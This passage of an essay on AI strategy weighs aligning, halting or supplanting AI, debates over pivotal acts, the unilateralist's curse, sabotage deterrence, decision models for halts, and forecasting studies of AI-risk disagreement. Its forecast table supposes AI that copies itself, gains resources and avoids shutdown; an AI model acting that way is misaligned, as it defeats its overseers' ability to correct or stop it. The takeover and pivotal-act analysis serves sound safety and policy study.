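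A halt can change this only if it is long and reliable. A five-year halt would help alignment researchers but end before the enhanced children started school. A 25-year halt might end just as they were finishing their training, with computers and algorithms much better than when it began. To give them an even chance, a halt would have to keep the risk of someone building dangerous AI below about 2% a year for 35 years.

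A halt of about 15 years could be long enough for adult enhancement, but nobody has yet shown that any method would have a large effect. Anyone who expects a halt to last for decades has good reason to fund genetic methods now, because most of the wait is for children to grow up, and that can't begin until the technology works.

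## When may one actor decide for everyone?

A lab that builds superintelligence imposes a risk on eight billion people, almost none of whom agreed to it. A government that forces everyone else to stop also decides for them. People can pursue any of the strategies together, but a small group could also attempt any of them alone.

| Strategy | What one actor might do alone | What it imposes on others |
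|---|---|---|
| Align | A lab builds superintelligence, or uses powerful AI to end the race | The risk that alignment fails, and the lab's choice of what the AI is for |
| Stop | A state sabotages its rivals' projects, or a bloc of states imposes a halt | The loss or delay of AI's benefits, and a risk of war |
| Supplant | A small group enhances itself or creates the first emulations | Dependence on people whom nobody else can match |

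The LessWrong essay *We're all in this together* describes enhancement and uploading as "less unilateral" ways to create superintelligence. That seems right for embryo selection, which is slow and would involve many families. It is less convincing for emulations, because the first group to have them could make thousands of copies before anyone else had any. In either case, everyone else would have to hope that the enhanced minds were trustworthy.

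A lab can also stop its own work, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It can do this without anyone's permission and keep publishing safety research for others to use, but its rivals may carry on. Actors who want to do more have to impose either danger or restraint on other people.

### What the AI is for

How much authority an aligned AI takes from others depends on what its makers plan to do with it. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, compared five "success stories" that safety researchers seemed to have in mind. One involves a singleton, a decision-maker with no effective rival in the world.

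| Success story | What the AI does | Lead over rivals it needs | Reliance on people being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to some account of human values | Large | Low |
| Pivotal tool | Performs one limited but decisive act, then waits for instructions | Large | High |
| Corrigible contender | Serves particular people, accepts their corrections and competes with other AIs | None | High |
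| Research assistant | Helps a project that is ahead to extend its lead | Small | Medium |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and solves other problems while world powers hold back more dangerous AI | None, but it needs strong global coordination | Medium |

A sovereign singleton takes all authority from everyone, probably for good. A pivotal tool takes much less in principle, since it might be used only to decide whether anyone else may build dangerous AI. But the people who control the tool still have an extremely powerful AI that obeys them, and they will be tempted to use it again. The makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while they are designing it, so the pivotal tool, though the more modest plan, depends more on the character of a few people.

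A research assistant takes the least authority, because it only helps people find things out. But a lab could use the answers from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, to study alignment or to perform a pivotal act. So a lab can't show that its plan is modest just by describing the kind of AI it is building.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is too early to argue about whose values a superintelligence should have. In *Aligned to whom?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that nobody can yet give an AI a chosen goal, so the first to build a superintelligence wouldn't get to use it, and that talking about it as a prize only encourages people to race. If builders could choose the goal, Yudkowsky and Soares would want the AI to pursue what all living humans would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. They call this coherent extrapolated volition,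 and suggest including everyone because that is the easiest group to agree on.

This would be a fairly generous use of a superintelligence, but it doesn't settle who may switch one on, because a lab could include everyone's wishes in the calculation without asking anyone whether to run it.

### The argument over pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single large action, usually by the first holder of powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that somebody would have to perform one:

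1. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. If the leading developers all hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.
3. A weak, safe AI doesn't help, because somebody else will build a stronger one.
4. The first developers must therefore use their AI to stop the rest, and no AI weak enough to be harmless could do this. If a weak one were enough, people could probably do the job now without it.

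He gave destroying all the world's AI chips as an example of how large the act would have to be, though he said he didn't advocate it. His argument makes alignment harder as well as more urgent, since the AI must be safe while carrying out an act that large.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, accepts that other projects would eventually build unsafe AI if the world let them. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he objects that merely planning to shut them down by force makes the world more dangerous. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. A lab with such a plan would need staff who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and they might not trust one another for long. Once they were able to shut other projects down, they would feel pressure to do it before anyone could stop them.

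Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI labs to have that job. A lab could instead show neutral outsiders what its systems can do and help them regulate the technology. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that many states and companies could each build part of a global defence against rogue AI. They could reach the same outcome in stages, without any one of them imposing it.

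Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He said somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. He is right that a shared process can involve force, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. But it matters who authorises the force and who can stop it, and several governments that can restrain one another are safer than a single lab.

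In another reply, one commenter argued that people support pivotal acts because they are much more pessimistic about persuading governments, not because they have made a logical mistake, and that it is no use giving the United Nations a job it won't do. That pessimism became somewhat less reasonable in 2026, because labs and politicians now take the danger more seriously, but no government has yet agreed to limit capabilities.

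According to a longer defence of pivotal acts, "safer" can mean either that a lab is less likely to cause a disaster itself or that a disaster is less likely overall. Adding checks and partners makes a cautious lab safer in the first sense, but if the delay lets a careless rival finish first, a disaster becomes more likely overall. Treating the subject as unmentionable is also risky, on this view, because somebody may end up improvising a pivotal act at the last minute. That is a good reason to discuss pivotal acts openly, but it doesn't answer Critch's complaint about labs that intend to perform one.

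A critic in *Pivotal acts means something specific* suspects that the term "pivotal act" does harm by encouraging people to look for heroic actions, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. The disagreement is partly about whether the world changes suddenly or through many small shifts.

A pivotal act doesn't have to be an attack. An older definition covers any event that greatly improves humanity's chances. One of its examples is an AI that creates emulations of 50 researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so they could do more than a year of alignment work in an hour. Rivals would have much less to fear from this than from an attack, but whoever chose the 50 people would still control the future.

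Critch's objection is strongest when several labs are only months apart, because each can still respond to what it thinks the others intend. It would matter less if one developer were far ahead and no government would act, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

### When good intentions aren't enough

Even if every actor wanted only what was best for humanity, there would be too many harmful acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose an act would do harm, any of N actors could perform it, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that somebody does it is

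1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The most optimistic actor decides for all of them. The last column of the table shows the effect of requiring more than half of the actors to agree.

| Actors | Chance of the harmful act if one is enough | Chance if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
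| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.01% |

These numbers depend heavily on mistakes being independent. AI labs read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and have similar financial reasons to think their work is safe. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10% however many labs there were, and a vote wouldn't reduce it.

Actors who can't hold a vote can still correct for the curse by asking, before they act, why nobody else has, and by assuming that the others considered acting and decided against it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance of extinction unless they act, while nine equally well-informed people put it at 10%. If all ten estimates deserve equal weight, the average is 18%, which makes a drastic act much harder to justify.

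The unilateralist's curse counts against building superintelligence at least as much as it counts against forcing others to stop. One overconfident lab can build it even if all the others hold back, just as one overconfident government can attack a project that was never dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when an act is irreversible. Building a misaligned superintelligence would be irreversible, but a government could end a mistaken halt, unless the halt had created a power nobody could remove.

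A voluntary treaty has the opposite problem, because one refusal can block it. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. If uncorrected, the curse leads to too much building, too many forced halts and too few agreed halts.

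A vote among those able to act has its own bias, because some people who could have learned to build advanced AI decided it was a bad idea and never did. A vote among the leading labs would leave them out, along with almost everyone else the decision affects. It would also include labs that intended to go ahead whatever the result, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest there may be a case for excluding those labs.

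A more serious objection is that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* concedes that rebels like him may have done good on balance, and a reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this. But people may remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record also can't include an act that killed everyone, so it is a poor guide to whether one lab should take that risk.

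Some unilateral acts have the advantage that other people can ignore them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if one state found a way to align AI and shared it, others would probably adopt it. They could check the method first, so an error in it would do much less damage.

### A coalition of democracies

A coalition of states has a stronger claim to decide than a company does. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would gain a lead in AI and use it to shape the world's rules. Carlsmith describes this as using rewards and penalties to bring other countries into a global regime for AI. The threat of permanent authoritarian rule is a large part of the case for the entente.

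Amodei also wants limits on what the coalition may do. The Decoder reports that in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. He also worried that AI could leave too few "fingers on the button". According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wants democracies to outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

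Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls this strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He thinks nobody has a convincing plan for keeping control of AGI, so neither side can win the race and both would do better to build powerful tools that they can control.

Amodei and Tegmark could agree completely that a worldwide dictatorship would be evil and still disagree about racing China to superintelligence. Suppose the first country to build superintelligence has only a 10% chance of controlling it. Even if China were certain to use that control to set up a permanent dictatorship, beating China would prevent one in at most one case out of ten. In the other nine, it wouldn't matter who won. If the chance of control were 90%, it would matter a great deal. So their dispute depends on how hard alignment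 is.

The coalition's plan might also fail even if it controls the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that alignment removes only one of several catastrophic risks, and that others, such as misuse, could arise long after AGI exists. The paper also questions whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers. If it couldn't, racing would still be dangerous but wouldn't provide the promised security.

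Carlsmith places international halts on a scale, from those that one country imposes on everyone to those that every country joins freely. A coalition that imposed its rules wouldn't have to share secrets with rivals to decide which systems were safe, but it would concentrate more power. Even a voluntary treaty can impose on countries that haven't joined. One draft, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in those countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if members merged their work into one project, it could become very powerful compared with any single member.

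### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI. They argued that an attempt to gain exclusive control could provoke fierce retaliation from China, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter every state from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike.

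Carlsmith sees an advantage in how this could grow out of existing rivalries, but he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while states can't defend their projects well. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raises the more basic doubt that a government won't be deterred if it considers losing its sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. The more decisive governments expect superintelligence to be, the more reason they have to build it and the more reason their rivals have to attack.

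Deterrence also carries the risk behind the unilateralist's curse, since any one state may act on a mistaken judgment. Suppose the United States and China each have a 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to seize control. Over five years there are ten chances for error, and the probability of at least one is again 65%. The 10% is only an illustration, but deterrence needs a very low rate of false alarms.

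### Would it be wrong even if it worked?

Most of these objections are about whether unilateral action would succeed. To find out whether someone also has a moral objection, one can ask them to imagine that success is guaranteed. That assumption removes Critch's worry about a more desperate race and Tegmark's worry about control. The objection that a few people had no right to use force against others, or to choose their future, would remain.

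That complaint is strong when the alternative is tolerable. It is weaker if everyone will otherwise die, because most people accept that someone may break down a stranger's door to put out a fire. With AI, though, the people who want to act are usually the same people who say there is an emergency, and others who have studied the evidence disagree. The moral question is therefore partly who gets to declare an emergency, and a lab that stands to gain power from the answer is a poor choice.

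People who build superintelligence need a justification too. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that most people would regard even a modest risk of extinction as an attack on them. Anyone who says that a halt requires people's consent should explain why a company may impose a risk of death without it. The two aren't quite equal, since a failed launch could kill everyone, which is worse than losing the opportunities a ban would take away. But a ban also has victims, including sick people who might have lived if superintelligence had come sooner.

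The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Because the statement requires both, its signatories would object to a launch that the public had rejected, however safe it was.

The statement is very short and doesn't specify how many people must agree or whether each country gets a separate say. Requiring unanimous consent would let one country block a safe and popular project, while a vote in the United States alone would leave out most of humanity. The statement also makes consent a condition for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. This difference is easier to defend if the ban is temporary and elected governments adopt it.

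### May the labs agree to slow down?

A dispute in September 2026 raised the question of consent in a more ordinary form. Six days after the heads of the four leading labs publicly backed a slower pace, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The subscribers called this an illegal agreement among competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

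According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A company that slows down alone decides only for itself, and a government answers to voters, but four companies that make a private pact decide for others without answering to voters.

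But a lab that slows down alone may achieve little. The plaintiffs themselves cite a July statement in which senior lab employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Antitrust law also mainly concerns harm to customers and competition, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. An agreement to slow down might deny subscribers a better chatbot while making billions of other people safer.

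Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and, in his September essay, asked the US government to help the labs talk, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the Trump administration rejected the idea and that Trump called AI takeover a hoax.

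China had a different objection, because Amodei's essay also proposed slowing Chinese progress and widening America's lead. The state newspaper *China Daily* called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". A federal law could give the labs' restraint the public authority that the subscribers say it lacks, but China would still have no say in the rules.

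## How do the beliefs combine into a choice of strategy?

Someone who doubts that alignment will work also has to ask whether a halt would work, and what would happen if it failed. A small model shows how the answers fit together. It uses four probabilities:

- a is the chance of a good outcome if AI development continues.
- b is the chance of a good outcome after a successful halt.
- f is the chance of a good outcome if people try for a halt and fail.
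- h is the chance that a halt succeeds if people try for one.

A good outcome means that humanity survives and stays in control of its future. Trying for a halt leads to one with probability hb + (1 − h)f, while continuing leads to one with probability a. As long as b is greater than f, trying is better when

h > (a − f) / (b − f)

The three people in the table are imaginary, and their numbers are only illustrative.

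| | a | f | b | Try for a halt if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 17% |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 4% |

The threshold depends on how much a failed attempt would lose (a − f) compared with how much a successful one would gain (b − a). The optimist could lose five percentage points or gain five, so wants at least even odds of success. The middle person could lose five points or gain 25, and the pessimist could lose one or gain 25.

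So a pessimist can think a halt very unlikely and still want people to try for one. The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational, self-preserving actor can choose to pause, however dangerous they think superintelligence is. This argument would change the pessimist's mind only if it lowered their h below 4%. The optimist would need much less persuading to oppose an attempt, since they would support one only if they thought it more likely than not to succeed.

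### What does a failed attempt cost?

If a failed attempt does no harm, f equals a and the threshold falls to zero. Any chance of success then justifies an attempt, provided that success would help. The choice therefore also depends on how much harm failure would do, though people seem to argue about this much less than about alignment.

Carlsmith worries that a badly planned attempt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer, or give up ground to authoritarian states. An agreement that works for a while and then collapses might be worse, because it would leave an overhang. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said the race might then resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power.

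Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a way to limit the damage in *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree on a "Plan A" that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving until it matches top human experts, then pauses while people and AIs work on alignment. Each country builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own chips to keep the other from taking them. This should make cheating less attractive, which raises h. It also raises f, because a new race would start with less computing power.

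A failed attempt could also leave the world safer. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares doubts Plan A would work but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI down completely. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write the plan, expects even a partial version to be useful.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, because the follower needs the whole year to catch up. If both countries pause, it falls to 27%. On these numbers, campaigners who persuaded only the leader to pause for a year would achieve nearly as much as if they had secured a treaty.

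Other kinds of one-sided restraint do harm in the same model. Some domestic safety rules slow the leader most just before its AI surpasses human experts, so the follower can catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. These rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's. Gan's percentages describe an invented scenario, so they can't establish the real value of f, but they show that f could be above or below a, depending on what remains after the attempt fails.

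### Which changes of mind matter?

Suppose all three people put h at 10%. The pessimist then wants to try for a halt, and the other two want to continue. Plan A gives similar estimates of the chance that something like its plan actually happens, with 5–20% from Rodriguez and Cox and 3–15% from Hamamoto. The chance of success if governments seriously tried should be higher, since these estimates allow for the possibility that they never try.

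The table shows how much one belief would have to change for each person to choose a different strategy. When a changes, f changes with it so that the harm of failing stays the same.

| Belief | Optimist tries for a halt if | Middle person tries for a halt if | Pessimist gives up on a halt if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a halt succeeds (h) | It rises from 10% to above 50% | It rises from 10% to above 17% | It falls from 10% to below 4% |
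| Chance of a good outcome if development continues (a) | It falls from 85% to below 45% | It falls from 50% to below 30% | It rises from 5% to above 21% |
| Chance of a good outcome after a halt (b) | No change is enough | It rises from 75% to above 95% | It falls from 30% to below 14% |
| Harm of a failed attempt (a − f) | It falls from 5 points to below 0.6 | It falls from 5 points to below 2.8 | It rises from 1 point to above 2.8 |

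The optimist already expects things to go well and thinks a halt would probably fail, so even proof that a halt would make AI perfectly safe wouldn't persuade them to support one. The middle person is the easiest to persuade. Modestly better prospects for a treaty would be enough, as would a way to make a failed halt about half as harmful. One could talk the pessimist out of a halt by arguing that researchers would make little use of the extra time.

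Real estimates can be close to the threshold. Eli Lifland, another of Plan A's authors, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under a verified slowdown and 25% in a race, according to Hamamoto. If a failed attempt lowered that 25% to 20%, h would have to be above about 10% for the attempt to be worthwhile. Both published ranges for h include 10%, so on these numbers some of the authors might think Plan A not worth attempting. But Lifland gives a 45% chance of avoiding takeover if the United States regulates AI at home and makes no deal with China. If a failed attempt at a treaty left such rules in place, f would be higher than a, and the attempt would be worthwhile whatever its chance of success.

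The answer also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Lifland puts the chance of a "great future" at 42% under the slowdown and 10% in a race. Assuming the same five-point loss, someone who cares only about reaching a great future would need h to be above about 14% to favor the slowdown. Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than racing.

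### Longer halts are safer but harder to keep

So far b and h have been separate beliefs, but a longer halt should raise b and lower h. In Gan's main scenario, extending the mutual pause from 12 months to 24 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 27% to 7%. The difficulty is keeping the agreement going for that long:

1. Computers keep improving during the pause, so a secret project could catch up with the paused leader more quickly. The time it needs falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years.
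2. The leader then has less time to discover the project and respond, so it takes more monitoring to deter cheating.
3. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

A 12-month pause would last, but a 24-month one would not. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the longest pause that would last rises to about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months. Technical work can therefore help a pause last, as well as making AI safer after the pause ends.

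If f is 15% in Gan's scenario, aiming for a 24-month pause is better than aiming for 12 months as long as the longer pause is at least three quarters as likely to succeed as the shorter one. But the low risk after a pause depends on the large assumption that the first country to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI too. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

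Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, considers much longer delays in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He expects any agreement to break down eventually and thinks hidden chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade, so he wants people to finish what they need to do within a decade or two, with the help of AI.

Soares prefers a complete shutdown because he expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. The AI Futures Project thinks a shutdown would be too unstable. Both think racing is very dangerous, but Soares has a lower b for Plan A, and the AI Futures Project has a lower h for a shutdown.

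The better of two kinds of halt is the one with the higher h × (b − f). Suppose a shutdown is half as likely to succeed as Plan A, and f is 20% for both. If a successful Plan A gives a 72% chance of a good outcome, Plan A is the better choice even if a successful shutdown guarantees one. If a successful Plan A gives only a 30% chance, a shutdown is better as long as its success gives more than a 40% chance.

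### Adding enhanced researchers

Supplanting AI adds two more probabilities. Let q be the chance that enhanced researchers are ready before a halt ends, and e the chance of a good outcome with their help. Working on enhancement then improves the overall chance of a good outcome by

h × q × (e − b)

For the pessimist, suppose h is 10%, q is 30% and e is 60%. The gain from enhancement is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. Trying for the halt gains 1.6 points, so enhancement is a useful addition. Both gains are small because the halt will probably fail.

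If the pessimist expects AI to arrive late, enhancement no longer depends on a halt. Even if q is only 20%, the gain is 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Expecting late AI therefore makes enhancement about 12 times as valuable, even if the pessimist's beliefs about genetics and the brain stay the same.

Enhancement matters in another way to people who, like MIRI's leaders, expect today's researchers to achieve little during a halt. Suppose b is 5% without enhancement, the same as if development continued. A temporary halt then gains nothing, so it isn't worth any risk. With q at 30% and e at 60%, the chance of a good outcome after a halt rises to 21.5%, and trying for a halt makes sense if h is above about 6%. For such a person, evidence against enhancement is also evidence against a halt, unless they think a ban could be permanent.

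The kind of halt also affects q. Carlsmith suggests an intense, AI-assisted effort to develop brain emulation as one way to use the time. This would need a lot of AI work and computing power, so if the halt were strict enough to forbid both, developing emulation would take much longer.

### Beliefs that change together

Real evidence usually changes several beliefs at once, although varying one at a time is still useful. Faster AI progress leaves less time for enhancement and negotiation. It could also weaken an agreement, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Visible misbehaviour by AI lowers a, but it may also frighten governments into acting and so raise h.

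These connections can reverse a decision. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case the optimist's numbers are right, and that otherwise it is hard and the pessimist's are right. Their average values are 0.45 for a, 0.42 for f and 0.60 for b, so they should try for a halt only if h is above 17%. They put h at 15%, so they decide against trying.

But suppose the 15% chance of a halt is an average of two cases. If alignment is easy, nothing alarming happens, so a halt has no chance. If it is hard, AI keeps misbehaving, so the chance is 30%. Trying for a halt then loses 5 points in the easy case and gains 6.8 in the hard one, an average gain of 0.9 points, so it is worth trying after all. If a hard problem stayed hidden until too late, a halt would be least likely when people needed it most, and trying would look worse than the averages suggest.

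They could do better still by preparing for a halt now but attempting one only if alignment proved hard. They would then avoid the five-point loss in the easy case, and the average gain would be 3.4 points. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". The gain depends on clear evidence arriving before the point of no return, and on the preparations having much smaller downsides than a full attempt.

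### Delay, timing and the use of force

The model also leaves out the downsides of a year's delay. If a successful halt had downsides equivalent to losing five points, they would cancel the whole benefit for the optimist, who would then never want a halt. The middle person's threshold would rise only from 17% to 20%, and the pessimist's from 4% to 5%.

Timing is missing too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies a pause that must keep risk below a fixed ceiling and finish before a rival catches up. The pause must start before the risk gets too high and last long enough to make later development safe. In one example, the best start that meets these requirements is month 13.5, which reduces the chance of catastrophe by 43 percentage points. Without the requirements, the best start would be month 9.2, for a reduction of 48 points.

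Finally, some people would refuse to sabotage a rival's data centres even if doing so improved the odds. Ruling out force could lower h, and the pessimist would stop trying for a halt if their h fell from 10% to 3%. But force could start a war, so ruling it out might also raise f.

### The best use of one more researcher

A person can think a halt is the best plan for the world and still do more good by working on alignment. For the pessimist with h at 10%, raising h by one percentage point raises the overall chance of a good outcome by only 0.26 points, because a halt still leaves a lot of risk. Technical work can help whether or not the halt succeeds, and if it raises both b and f by one point, the overall chance also rises by one point.

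So the pessimist should choose technical work unless they could raise h by almost four times as many points as they could raise b and f. For the middle person, the ratio is a little over three. Many people's skills are much more useful for one kind of work than the other, which could easily matter more than these ratios. The pessimist may also think another alignment researcher would achieve almost nothing, whereas a campaigner might have some effect.

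Small fields can be attractive for the same reason. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and thinks a massive increase in effort could make a major difference. Someone might therefore reasonably join the field even if they expect emulation to arrive too late.

Carlsmith wants people to put effort where it improves humanity's chances most, which may not be where it protects against the worst case. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he imagines a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. Preparing for that could lead people to support a highly coercive world government, which has its own dangers, even though the breakthrough might never happen.

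Pursuing several plans may also be safer than relying on one. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that all have to hold for Google's 2025 safety plan to work. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. With three independent plans that each had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 66%. Aligning, stopping and supplanting AI depend on one another, so pursuing all three gives less protection than that figure suggests, though still more than relying on one.

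Carlsmith similarly thinks restraint and technical work should proceed together, and he disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up on alignment and promote a ban. He accepts that concentrating on a ban would make more sense if one were highly confident that humanity could survive only by banning advanced AI for decades, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

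## Do these beliefs explain who favours which strategy?

The decision model shows what people should favour if they act on their beliefs. If it also describes how they choose, people who favour different strategies should give different probabilities, and anyone who switches strategy should have changed a belief first. Researchers have learned a fair amount about the probabilities people give but very little about how they choose a strategy.

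### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 of why informed people disagree about AI risk. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

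For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

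The arguments caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One had halved an estimate of 60%, partly because a slowdown now looked more likely.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other side would have said. But the groups broke the problem into steps differently. Sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. With six independent steps, for example, the risk is under 2% if catastrophe needs six failures that each have a 50% chance, but 47% if survival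 needs six successes that each have a 90% chance.

The groups were closer on questions about the longer term. Both saw about a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as halving the population, over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned participants expected this in 2045. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about timing.

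In an earlier and larger tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), four months of discussion also did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. Such a lack of movement may be fairly normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers academic disputes more broadly, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% called it complicated.

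### How much can one fact change?

Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. The table gives the median answers to six of them. Each number is a separate median, so the two risks in each row don't always average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
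|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
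| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |

Rosenberg and colleagues scored these questions in two ways. The first, value of information, is how much one person should expect to learn from the answer. In their example, a concerned forecaster whose estimate is 25% considers a crux with a 20% chance of happening. The estimate falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average must still be 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because anyone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should raise it already.

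To turn this into a score, one can measure the uncertainty in a forecast p as

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

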